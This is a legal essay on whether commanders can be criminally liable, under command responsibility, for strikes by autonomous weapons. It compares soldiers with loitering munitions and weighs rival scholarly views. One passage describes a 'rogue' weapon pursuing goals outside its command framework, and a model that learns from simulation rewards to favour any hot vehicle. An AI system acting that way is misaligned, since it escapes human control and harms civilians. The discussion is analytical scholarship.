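# Command responsibility and intent: autonomous weapons compared with human soldiers

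## What are commanders answerable for, and what is an autonomous weapon?

Command responsibility (some lawyers call it superior responsibility) is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Judges and diplomats developed it for human armies, where soldiers follow or exceed an officer's orders and a court later examines what the officer knew and did. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Countries are already developing and using such weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). If one kills a family on a farm, no soldier chose that family as a target. Lawyers disagree about whether the commander who launched it resembles an officer whose soldiers got out of control, someone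 who fired a stray shell, or neither.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The law tolerates some incidental harm, so civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach. Only serious violations are war crimes, and a person is guilty of one only with the mental element that the crime requires, meaning a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. State responsibility is a separate matter. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the general rules on state responsibility do not themselves require fault by any official, so a state can be responsible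 for a strike even if no individual is convicted.

### Committing, ordering, failing to stop

Take an officer whose unit is holding prisoners. If he shoots one, he has committed a war crime. If he tells a sergeant to shoot one and the sergeant does, he is guilty of ordering it. If he does neither, but hears that his men are killing prisoners at night and goes to bed, he may be guilty of failing to prevent or punish the killings. Only this failure is command responsibility. (A commander can also be an accomplice, for instance by knowingly supplying the ammunition.)

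Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person can commit a crime directly, jointly with others or through another person. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, apply this rule to software that attacks computer systems, and most of their argument also applies to physical weapons. They write that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians is a perpetrator, and so is one who is aware that such killings will happen in the ordinary course of events. In such cases the weapon is a means of killing, and its autonomy makes little difference to the charge.

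Buchan and Tsagourias think that a commander can be directly guilty when the targets are stable and the commander has planned the strikes in advance. On open-ended missions, where the weapon makes its own targeting choices in a changing environment, they argue that nobody can say the commander intended a war crime, knew that one would occur or assisted in it. This argument seems too sweeping, since a commander can know that a weapon is unreliable, but it explains why they turn to command responsibility, which does not require that the commander wanted the crime.

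When prosecutors prove both direct and command responsibility for the same conduct, international tribunals convict on direct responsibility and count the accused's position of command against him at sentencing. In practice, command responsibility matters most when the direct charge fails.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The Hague Regulations of 1899 required lawful forces to have a commander responsible for his subordinates. The modern doctrine that commanders can be criminally liable for inaction is usually traced to the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese Fourteenth Area Army in the Philippines, where his troops killed prisoners of war, guerrillas and civilians. In late 1945 an American military commission in Manila tried him for "unlawfully disregarding and failing to discharge his duty as commander". The charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings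 or known of them. The commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene.

The case left open how much a commander must know, and much of the later law concerns that question. In the trial of the German High Command at Nuremberg, American judges required a "personal dereliction" beyond rank alone, meaning that either the act was directly traceable to the commander or his failure to supervise amounted to criminal negligence.

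Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, was the first treaty to set out command responsibility thoroughly. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches, suppress and report those that occur, make sure their troops know the rules, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and who did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The drafters were writing about people, as Article 87 concerns members of the armed forces under commanders "and other persons under their control".

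In 1993 the United Nations Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Article 7(3) of its statute turned the principle of command responsibility into a rule that judges could apply. The tribunal for Rwanda was given a matching rule a year later, and most of the detailed case law comes from these two courts. Article 28 of the Rome Statute then restated the doctrine in separate paragraphs for military commanders and civilian superiors, and it requires the prosecution to prove more against civilians.

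### What Article 28 requires

Buchan and Tsagourias break Article 28 into three elements:

1. There is a relationship of superior and subordinate, in which the superior has effective control, meaning a material ability to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.
2. The superior knew or should have known that subordinates were about to commit crimes or had committed them.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to submit the matter to the competent authorities for investigation and prosecution.

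All of this presupposes an underlying crime, the subordinate's own, without which the superior has nothing to answer for.

Article 28 also requires that the crimes occurred "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly, a causal link that the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute did not require. If a colonel ignores three reports that one of his companies is burning villages, and the company burns a fourth, the prosecution can connect his inaction to the fourth village. The connection is much harder to draw if the company burned only one village, without any warning, and the colonel then covered it up. His failure to punish came after the crime, so it could not have caused that crime and could at most have encouraged the next one.

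The wording of Article 28 bears on an older dispute about what the commander is guilty of. On one view, he is liable for the subordinate's crime, so if his soldiers murdered, he is convicted in respect of murder. On the other, his offence is his own neglect of duty in connection with the murders. The text favours the first view, since it makes commanders responsible "for" crimes their forces commit. Buchan and Tsagourias cite the International Criminal Court's 2016 trial judgment against the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in support of that reading.

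The best-known statement of the neglect view is the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2005 trial judgment acquitting Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army officer. The tribunal's case law also spoke of responsibility "for the acts of his subordinates". The judges took this to mean that, because of his subordinates' crimes, the commander is responsible for his own failure to act. They wrote that "a commander is responsible not as though he had committed the crime himself". The punishment should still be in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' crimes, so neglect that leads to a massacre should be punished more severely than neglect that leads to looting.

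Buchan and Tsagourias side with Halilović. They argue that people should answer for their own culpable omissions. They also argue that Article 25 of the Rome Statute already covers participation in other people's crimes, so reading Article 28 as another form of participation either undermines Article 25 or makes Article 28 pointless. Finally, they appeal to the doctrine's purpose, which is to make commanders the guarantors of lawful conduct by their forces. These are good reasons for wanting the law to be that way, but they are less convincing as a reading of Article 28, because its causal requirement supports the opposite view. If neglect were the whole offence, the prosecution would hardly need to show that it produced the crime. Some scholars don't choose between the two readings and treat the doctrine as a hybrid.

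The choice between these views matters more when the subordinate is a machine. If the commander is liable for the crime itself, he shares in a wrong that somebody else committed, and a machine has no guilt to share. The neglect view leaves more room to treat machines as analogous to human subordinates because the commander's guilt is his own, although even the Halilović judges referred throughout to crimes by subordinates.

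### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Diplomats and most scholars define autonomous weapons by what they do, not how they look, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot picks each target from a distant control room is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions without further instructions, is one under most definitions, and armed forces have had such missiles for decades. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet the definition.

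The US Department of Defense's 2023 definition is typical. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" here means attack). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this as the standard view and point out how broad it is. It covers landmines, and might cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and "engages" them with propaganda. Read literally, it also covers human soldiers, who can select and engage targets without further input once sent out. Lundgren and Wood propose adding the words "machine-based" to exclude soldiers, and specifying other features, such as the kind of target, as the discussion requires.

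Narrower definitions have not worked well. A 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the government to declare that it had no such weapons and no intention of developing them. It has since softened that definition. Other scholars have required an "artificial agent" that can alter its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that agency, in law and ethics, implies being able to take responsibility for one's choices, so the definition either describes science fiction or assumes an answer to the question in dispute. They are right, because whether a machine can stand in a soldier's place under Article 28 should be settled by argument rather than by definition.

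Governments have slowly come to accept the functional approach too. Since 2017 the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed the subject under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft added that a system still counts if a human sets the parameters of the target. Otherwise any system could be excluded, since somebody always sets them.

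In September 2026 the group adopted a final report by consensus, and its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, presented the agreed characterization at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Lundgren and Wood quote the agreed wording as referring to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They doubt that the addition narrows much, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that states at the review conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one.

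These weapons are legally awkward because of the gap between activation and strike. People decide in advance what the weapon should look for and express it as a target profile, the set of sensor features that makes the weapon treat something as a target. Several people may contribute to the profile, from designers to the officer who activates the weapon. The profile describes a type of thing, not a particular tank at a particular crossroads. Bo and colleagues stress that, as a result, the user may not know at the moment of activation what or whom the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when.

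### How much a human does, and how the software works

Military writers classify human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target and attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, the machine may propose a target, but a person must approve each strike. With a human *on* the loop, the machine strikes unless a supervising person vetoes it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. The American definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, because the machine carries out the strike if nobody uses the veto. It excludes weapons that must wait for approval.

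Stuxnet is a clear example of a system that ran without contact with the people behind it. This computer worm entered the Iranian nuclear facility at Natanz, probably on a USB stick, found particular models of Siemens industrial controllers and made the centrifuges spin until many of them broke. Buchan and Tsagourias use the example because the facility had no connection to the wider internet, so nobody outside could communicate with the worm once it was inside, although the attack did not take place in an armed conflict.

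The labels describe tasks better than whole machines. Lundgren and Wood use the American military's division of an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. A weapon may be autonomous at one stage and wait for a human at another. A weapon that follows a vehicle a person has already identified is far less troubling than one that finds the vehicle itself.

Autonomous weapons also differ in how their software works, regardless of how closely anyone watches them. A weapon with fixed rules follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as "attack any source of radar signals in this frequency band". A weapon with a trained model frozen before use relies on patterns that software extracted from many example images or signals, and those patterns stay the same after deployment. A weapon with in-field learning changes its behaviour based on data it gathers after deployment.

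A frozen model can still surprise its users, because nobody wrote out the patterns it relies on, but testers and soldiers at least deal with the same software. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, they lose that assurance. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly could not pass legally required testing. The December 2025 draft would have had states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

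### The patrol and the munition

A commander must destroy armoured vehicles in a ten-square-kilometre stretch of farmland within two hours. Civilians are working there with tractors and a combine harvester. The commander can send either a patrol led by a sergeant and armed with anti-tank missiles, or a loitering munition. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area while searching for a target and then dives onto it.

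The patrol gets a briefing on where to go, what to destroy and who is in the fields, while the munition gets a boundary, a two-hour limit and a target profile. The profile might combine a hot engine, a hull of a certain length and tracks instead of wheels. Some large combine harvesters could match it, because they have hot engines, run on tracks and can be about as long as an armoured vehicle. An operator can set the munition to wait for approval before striking, in which case it is not acting as an autonomous weapon. The operator can also set it to strike unless someone stops it, or to fly with no radio link.

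In some respects this is an easy case for an autonomous weapon. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC reasons that a civilian bus carrying troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again when the weapon strikes it in the afternoon, whereas a tank is very unlikely to have become a civilian object by then. The commander has also limited the mission by area, duration and type of target, all of which the December 2025 draft listed among the ways to control a weapon's effects. The remaining risk is mainly that the weapon will misidentify its target.

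Suppose the harvester burns and its driver dies. If soldiers on the patrol saw what it was and fired anyway, they committed a war crime. The commander is also guilty if he ordered them to do it. He may be guilty under Article 28 if he knew, or should have known, that this patrol was about to fire at farmers, and sent it out anyway. But if the soldiers honestly mistook the harvester for an armoured vehicle, they did not intentionally attack a civilian, and unless they committed some other crime, there is no crime for which Article 28 could hold the commander responsible.

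A commander who loads the munition with a profile that matches farm machinery because he wants to hit the farmers is a perpetrator, just as he would be with a rifle. If one of his soldiers loads that profile without his approval, the crime is that of a human subordinate, and Buchan and Tsagourias note that command responsibility can certainly apply to soldiers who misuse such weapons. The hard case is when the commander chose a profile for armoured vehicles in good faith, nobody tampered with it, and the munition matched the harvester. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat the weapon itself as the subordinate, arguing that it operates within a system of command and control much as soldiers do. A prosecutor who accepted that would still have to show that the subordinate committed a crime, and the munition cannot commit one because it has no state of mind.

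## Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that judges built command responsibility around relations between people. They want to extend it to autonomous weapons because they think a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" his relationship with his soldiers. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that the doctrine governs relations between people, and that controlling a tool is fundamentally different from controlling people. If she is right, Article 28 never applies between a commander and a weapon, and a court need not ask what the commander knew or did. A court that rejected her argument would still face the problem of the underlying crime.

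### One system of command

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon's independence is no reason to deny it the status of a subordinate. Soldiers make many decisions themselves, within limits that their superiors set, and the law still treats them as subordinates. An autonomous weapon also selects targets within limits that other people set. Commanders direct both soldiers and machines through a single system of command and control, which includes people, equipment, procedures, training and legal authority. They use it to plan operations, follow their progress and correct mistakes. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that commanders control soldiers through personal and institutional means and weapons through technical ones, but they don't think this defeats the analogy.

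In a 2014 paper that Ohlin (2016) quotes at length in *The Combatant's Stance*, the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn wrote that soldiers are themselves autonomous weapon systems. A soldier reasons for herself, but as an agent of responsible command, which sets the parameters. Preparing a soldier could therefore be a template for preparing a weapon. Spadaro also cites Corn, for the observation that commanders may have little influence over how a weapon behaves and have to trust that its developers made it capable of complying with the law. A company commander can watch a recruit for months and take him off patrol if he seems unsteady, but is unlikely to know a munition that well.

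Spadaro relies partly on the wording of the treaties. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to persons, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to forces and subordinates. Commentators read "forces" as organised armed forces, groups and units. She also points out that officers can delegate authority all the way down to a private because a human being at each level takes on responsibility with it, while the superior keeps a duty to oversee the subordinate. Military training assumes that recruits arrive with common sense and a basic morality, which a weapon lacks. Nor can a superior punish a weapon.

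Her best argument comes from the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who holds that soldiers and weapons differ in kind because only soldiers have legal obligations. The US Department of Defense likewise states in its law of war manual that the rules on attacks bind persons, not the weapons themselves. A commander has a duty to make sure that subordinates know their obligations and to stop them from breaching them. That duty cannot apply to a weapon, which has no obligations. Buchan and Tsagourias describe accurately how a commander manages a weapon, but much of their description would also apply to ordinary equipment such as a supply truck.

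The philosopher Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that autonomous weapons are sophisticated tools, neither praiseworthy nor blameworthy, but that commanders can still deserve blame for what these weapons do. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who left his checkpoint with three comrades, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, but his superiors left him on duty. Schieman thinks their blame is more or less independent of Green's, because they kept in the field someone who could not kill discriminately. A commander who fields a weapon with the same defect is open to a similar charge. This moral argument is persuasive and doesn't require the weapon to be a subordinate. Command responsibility in law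 requires more, and in Green's case a prosecutor would have had a human subordinate who committed murder with full intent.

### Ten signs of control

The trial judges who convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 drew on earlier cases to list ten factors that may indicate effective control. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018, but on other grounds, and lawyers still use the list. Buchan and Tsagourias write that most of the factors apply to autonomous weapons, while Spadaro calls the factors largely anthropocentric. Neither article goes through the list item by item, and doing so gives a mixed result.

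| Indicator of effective control | Does it fit a weapon? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's official position and actual tasks | Yes | An officer can have charge of a weapon, on paper and in practice. |
| Power to issue orders, including orders to fight | With strain | An operator can enter a target profile, a boundary and a time limit. The weapon runs on these settings without understanding them as orders. |
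| Capacity to ensure that subordinates follow orders | With strain | Testing, monitoring and an override do part of this work. After a launch without a radio link, only the earlier testing and settings remain. |
| Capacity to place units under another commander or change the command structure | With strain | A commander can transfer a weapon to another unit, but only its human crew gets a new superior. |
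| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to start investigations | With strain | A commander can replace a weapon and have engineers examine it. Promotion and discipline have no application. |
| Authority to send forces to the fighting and withdraw them | Yes | A commander can deploy a weapon and, if a link exists, recall it. |
| Independent access to, and control over, the means of war, such as weapons and communications | Yes, but only as equipment | The judges counted weapons among the things that a commander controls. |
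| Control over finances | With strain | Money buys repairs and updates, but it gives no hold over a weapon as pay does over soldiers. |
| Capacity to represent the forces in negotiations or with outsiders | No | A weapon has no position for anyone to represent. |
| Public standing as a representative of the ideology that subordinates share | No | A weapon has no beliefs. |

Buchan and Tsagourias can reasonably say that most of the indicators fit. The two that don't fit at all do little to weaken their argument, because the indicators are evidence rather than requirements. A colonel, for example, commands his regiment even if he has no say in the army's finances or politics.

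The more serious objection is that the indicators that fit an autonomous weapon fit other weapons equally well. A commander can send a howitzer forward, restrict its field of fire, replace it or bring it back. As Spadaro points out, nobody suggests that this makes the howitzer his subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that a howitzer never selects a target, so it makes no choices for a commander to control. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't deal with the seventh indicator, control over weapons. The Bemba judges treated this as a sign that somebody controls *people*, since the man who hands out the rifles can probably make the riflemen listen. If weapons could be subordinates, they would be both the subordinates and the means of controlling them.

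Buchan and Tsagourias find effective control easiest to establish when a commander can watch the weapon in real time, adjust its instructions and abort the mission. Control becomes doubtful when the weapon strikes faster than a person can react, sends back more data than anyone can read, or runs inside a closed network as Stuxnet did. The prosecution would then have to prove control case by case. This is a difficulty for their proposal because they turned to command responsibility to deal with open-ended missions, where effective control is often hardest to prove.

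The Bemba judges also listed signs that a commander lacks control, including the presence of intermediaries between him and his forces. For an autonomous weapon, the obvious intermediaries are programmers, who write the software before deployment and may update it during the mission. Buchan and Tsagourias think that a programmer inside the chain of command normally strengthens the commander's control, because the programmer doesn't decide when to launch, what to attack or when to withdraw. A programmer outside the chain might count as a second commander if he fixes the operational scenarios in advance and the officer relies on his work without question. They expect this to be very rare, and they exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who approve weapons for military use. Soldiers have no real equivalent of a programmer, since a drill instructor influences how a recruit behaves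 but can't directly rewrite his judgment during a mission.

### Error, disobedience and the "rogue" weapon

Another sign that a commander lacks control is that his forces disregard orders. This could help the defence. Suppose the commander sends the loitering munition to destroy armoured vehicles and it dives onto a combine harvester. If that counted as disobedience, the wrongful strike would itself be evidence that he lacked control, and he would be harder to hold responsible the worse the weapon performed.

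Buchan and Tsagourias avoid this result by distinguishing error from disobedience. A soldier who shoots a farmer after hearing that farmers are off limits has understood the order and disregarded it. A weapon can't disregard an order, so when it departs from what the commander wanted, it is still carrying out the order but processing the information differently from how he expected. The munition struck the harvester because the harvester matched its target profile. The same applies to a weapon that strikes a target its commander never specified but that belongs to a type he authorised. In both situations a court may still doubt how much control he had, but it can't cite disobedience as evidence that he lacked it.

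This seems right as a description of the machine, but it weakens the analogy it is meant to protect. Command responsibility exists because subordinates have wills of their own and sometimes commit crimes their superiors didn't order. If the munition only executes its instructions, well or badly, then the strike on the harvester looks like the commander's own attack gone wrong, more like a shell that lands short than a massacre by his troops.

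The exception is what Buchan and Tsagourias call a "rogue" weapon, one that acts on its own initiative in pursuit of a goal outside the framework of command. The commander has no effective control over such a weapon, so they conclude that command responsibility cannot arise. They don't explain how a court would recognise one. A munition with fixed rules could hardly qualify, but one with a trained model is harder to classify. If the model scored points in simulation for every vehicle it hit, it might learn to favour any hot vehicle, armoured or not. An engineer could say that the munition had acquired a goal of its own, or that it was processing the commander's order badly. Both descriptions are defensible, yet on this account the commander might be liable only under the second.

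### Could the machine have a guilty mind?

Suppose a munition killed a civilian, and a court accepted that the munition was a subordinate under effective control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute would still require a crime, and Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. It is disputed whether the subordinate must satisfy every element of the crime, including the mental element, or whether the prohibited act is enough. Buchan and Tsagourias defend both routes to a conviction but prefer the second.

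The first route is to argue that the weapon has the mental element. Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. On this view, a weapon is aware of a circumstance when it senses or recognises it, and aware of a consequence when its code already contains the expected result. The International Criminal Court requires virtual certainty about consequences, and the argument is that a weapon could have this too, depending on how its programmers dealt with uncertainty.

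This uses the word "aware" very loosely. A smoke alarm senses smoke, and its circuit connects smoke to noise, but it doesn't know that the house is on fire. Spadaro objects that a guilty mind implies blameworthiness, which belongs to humans. This objection may be too broad, since people can intend a killing and still be blameless, for instance because of insanity.

If sensing and classifying amount to knowledge, the munition "knew" it was attacking an armoured vehicle, because its software classified the harvester as one. Like a patrol that honestly made the same mistake, it committed no crime. Attributing a mind to the weapon therefore leaves the prosecution without the guilty subordinate it needs. Doing so would help the prosecution only if the software correctly recognised people as civilians and the weapon struck them anyway, and then the obvious suspect would be whoever set it up to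 do that.

Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* describes a bolder version of the idea by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. Hallevy writes of "algorithmic mens rea", patterns in code that mirror human intent, particularly when a system repeatedly targets protected people. He would hold such a system criminally liable, much as corporations are. The comparison is weak. As Spadaro explains, an American company is guilty because its human agents committed crimes on its behalf and for its benefit. When a weapon kills a farmer whom nobody meant to kill, there is no human guilt to attribute to the weapon. German law doesn't hold even companies criminally responsible, because it ties guilt to the capacity to choose between right and wrong. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

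### Is the prohibited act enough?

The second route separates the wrongful act from the guilt of whoever performed it. On this view, a wrongful attack on civilians is an objective fact, and it counts as the underlying crime even though the weapon had no state of mind. The court judges the state of mind of the commander who failed to prevent the attack.

Buchan and Tsagourias support this partly with existing practice. A commander can be liable even if nobody has identified the soldiers responsible, and a court can hardly examine the mind of an unknown man. But if soldiers of a known unit lined up forty villagers and shot them, the judges still require intent and can infer it from the manner of the killing without knowing any names. They also note that a commander must intervene when he suspects that a crime is coming, before all its elements are present. That rule determines when his duty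 to act begins, which is a separate question from what must have happened before a court can convict him.

They add that tribunals have applied command responsibility to inchoate (uncompleted) crimes, such as attempts. But this example supports the opposite conclusion. A soldier who shoots at a prisoner and misses has the full mental element but completes only part of the act, while the munition completes the act without any mental element. If the law accepts the soldier's attempt as an underlying crime, that shows how much weight it puts on intent.

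In their most interesting argument, Buchan and Tsagourias infer that command responsibility needs a wrongful act but not a guilty subordinate, and that a weapon can carry out the wrongful act. Suppose a soldier with a severe mental illness kills civilians and a court finds him not responsible. His commander knew of the illness, gave him a rifle and ignored the warnings. Buchan and Tsagourias say the soldier's illness doesn't protect the commander, and it would be strange if it did. They contrast this case with a killing in self-defence, where the soldier did nothing wrongful and the commander therefore had nothing to prevent.

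Spadaro doesn't dispute this distinction between excuses and justifications. She sets out the view of Chantal Meloni, a scholar of command responsibility, that when a subordinate has an excuse, the superior is still liable for failing to prevent the killing or refer it to the authorities, but not for failing to punish someone who cannot lawfully be punished. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional. They release a particular person, in particular circumstances, from a responsibility he would otherwise bear, whereas a machine by its nature always lacks the mental element.

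That answer is correct, but on its own it doesn't quite meet the argument, since someone could reply that a permanent incapacity excuses even more thoroughly than a temporary one. A better reply is that many excused offenders do have the intent that the crime requires. The sick soldier may believe that the villagers are demons and still intend to kill every person in front of him. Or a soldier may shoot prisoners because an officer is holding a gun to his head, and he too means to kill them. What these men lack is blame. Their cases show that a commander can answer for an intentional killing by a blameless subordinate. They don't show that he can answer for a killing that nobody intended. (Some mental impairments do remove intent altogether, and those cases would help Buchan and Tsagourias more, but they are a narrow basis for a general rule.)

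The idea that the act is enough faces another difficulty, because civilian deaths in war don't by themselves prove a breach. A lawful strike that kills a civilian can look exactly like a criminal one from the outside. The difference usually depends on the attacker's intended target and what he knew. Without these, it is hard to say which of a weapon's strikes would count as the "objective" crime that the commander should have prevented.

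Their remaining argument relies on the neglect view of the doctrine, under which the subordinate's guilt should matter less. But even that view presupposes crimes by subordinates. Spadaro sees no convincing reason to drop the requirement that someone satisfy every element of the crime, and the current wording of Article 28 favors her position.

### Treating the weapon as if it had intentions

Ohlin considers machine minds from the enemy's point of view. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people predict a chess program's moves by crediting it with beliefs and desires, and that this works whether or not the program has any. Similarly, a soldier facing a sophisticated autonomous weapon can't read its code, so to anticipate its next move he has to suppose that it is trying to destroy him, is manoeuvring to avoid detection, and follows some rules about whom to attack.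 Ohlin calls this the combatant's stance. A computer passes Alan Turing's test if an evaluator exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a person. Ohlin proposes a battlefield version, which a weapon passes if its opponents, at a distance, must deal with it as they would with a human soldier.

People seem to adopt something like this stance easily. Spadaro cites research by Verdiesen in which military and civilian staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone.

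None of this supplies the missing mental element, and Ohlin doesn't claim that it does. He treats the combatant's stance as a practical necessity that leaves the weapon's moral status open. A soldier under fire has no reason to care whether a machine is only copying intelligent behaviour, and he attributes intentions to it because he has nothing else to go on. A criminal court does have a reason to care, and it may also have better evidence. Investigators may recover the munition's logs and target profile, and could use them to explain the strike on the harvester without attributing intentions to the munition.

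Ohlin thinks that the commander's guilt doesn't depend on the weapon's status. He relies on indirect perpetration, the doctrine that someone who commits a crime through another person is himself a perpetrator. After Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, the German scholar Claus Roxin extended this doctrine to leaders who act through a whole organisation, provided that it carries out orders as a matter of course and its members are replaceable. Lawyers had long compared such bureaucracies to machines, and Ohlin points out that a real machine meets Roxin's conditions rather well. The weapon may have discretion over how to carry out its task, since the members of a bureaucracy have that too. The weapon's own guilt is also irrelevant, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute applies whether or not the other person is criminally responsible. Some legal systems used to require that the instrument be innocent.

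According to Zamani, the international lawyer Paola Gaeta has similarly proposed treating weapons as "unwitting intermediaries" for the people who use them. She would require that the user had sufficient control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcomes.

Article 25 refers to another *person*, so a weapon fits its wording no better than it fits Article 28, although a commander who kills with a thing is a direct perpetrator anyway. The larger limitation is that an indirect perpetrator must himself have the mental element. The doctrine therefore does not cover the commander who chose the profile in good faith, only the one who launched the munition in order to kill farmers, and that commander's guilt was never in doubt.

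### When the operator is innocent too

The commander may not be the person who launches the weapon. Suppose a colonel tells a sergeant to clear the farmland of armoured vehicles, and the sergeant chooses the target profile and launches the munition. The colonel and the sergeant have an ordinary relationship of superior and subordinate, and Spadaro agrees that command responsibility applies to it. She says the same of programmers and developers, if they have superiors and a war crime can be ascribed to them.

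The sergeant, however, didn't intend to attack a civilian. He thought the profile matched only armoured vehicles, and he couldn't see the harvester when the munition struck. Spadaro concludes that if the weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from forming the necessary intent, the operator commits no crime, so his superior can't be held responsible under Article 28. Treating the sergeant rather than the weapon as the subordinate therefore doesn't solve the doctrine's problem, because he lacks the required intent too.

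If the prohibited act were enough, the colonel could be guilty even if the sergeant who launched the munition was not. That could make sense, since the colonel might have read a test report that the sergeant never saw. But then the real complaint against the colonel is that he put a defective weapon into use, which would be just as true if he had launched it himself. Spadaro also worries about fairness, because command responsibility already allows a court to convict a superior who only should have known about crimes that other people committed deliberately. Convicting him for harm that nobody intended would widen the gap between what he did and what he is punished for.

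Her analysis changes after the first accident. Once the colonel and the sergeant learn that the munition mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles, both are on notice. If the sergeant launches it again over the same fields with the required state of mind, he commits a war crime, and the colonel is responsible for failing to stop him. This is ordinary command responsibility, with a guilty human subordinate. The sergeant's crime may still be hard to prove. If the munition misidentifies one harvester in fifty, he knows he is taking a risk, but he is nowhere near virtually certain that a farmer will die.

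### Soldier, child, dog or weapon

Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, explains that whether deploying an autonomous weapon is lawful can depend on whether it is compared to a weapon or a combatant. The law of weapons regulates design and requires that a weapon be capable of lawful use. The law of combatants regulates behaviour through training and accountability. An autonomous weapon judged as a weapon satisfies the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants if people can use it discriminately, but it fails that duty if judged as a combatant because, in her assessment, it couldn't tell civilians from fighters by itself.

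Campaigners on both sides compare autonomous weapons to soldiers or to other weapons when it suits their argument. Supporters of a ban describe killer robots that lack mercy and can't answer for their crimes, then cite earlier bans on weapons as precedents. Their opponents describe a more precise weapon, then a better soldier who never gets tired or angry. Crootof admits that she has switched between the analogies herself.

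She thinks the comparison with soldiers exaggerates a weapon's independence. An operator may be able to take full control of the weapon mid-mission by flipping a switch, which no officer can do with a sergeant. The comparison with ordinary weapons understates that independence. States review new weapons for legality before fielding them, assuming that somebody will notice and assess any important change. A weapon that learns in the field could become significantly different from the one the reviewers approved.

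Child soldiers act for themselves and yet escape criminal liability, but they are a weak middle case between soldiers and munitions. States ban their use to protect the children, and munitions need no such protection. Crootof also groups children with animals and autonomous weapons as lacking the state of mind for a war crime, but a boy of fifteen can certainly intend to kill. The International Criminal Court cannot prosecute him because its statute excludes people under eighteen from its jurisdiction, so he is much closer to the excused soldier than to the munition.

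In a shorter version of her argument, written for Just Security, Crootof suggests that animals may be the best analogy. In the Second World War, soldiers trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. Such a dog acts independently and responds to training, but nobody can teach it the law of armed conflict or hold it responsible for a war crime. The analogy is close but nearly useless to lawyers, because there is hardly any law on animal combatants.

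Crootof adds that all four comparisons suggest a single physical entity, whereas an autonomous weapon may be malware or a network of sensors and robots. She concludes that no existing category is adequate and that states need supplementary rules. But she allows that the best analogy can depend on the legal question. A driverless truck may be a vehicle when the question is whether speed limits apply, but something more like a driver or an employee when a court must decide who is liable after it hits a car.

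That concession favours Spadaro's position on Article 28, where the question is who can owe legal duties and commit crimes. An autonomous weapon, like any other weapon, can do neither. Crootof objects that if such a weapon unexpectedly destroys a hospital, this view makes the destruction an accident for which nobody is criminally liable. The same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions, so the objection is to the outcome, which may be a good reason to change the law but doesn't make the weapon a subordinate.

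## How does supervising a weapon differ from supervising soldiers?

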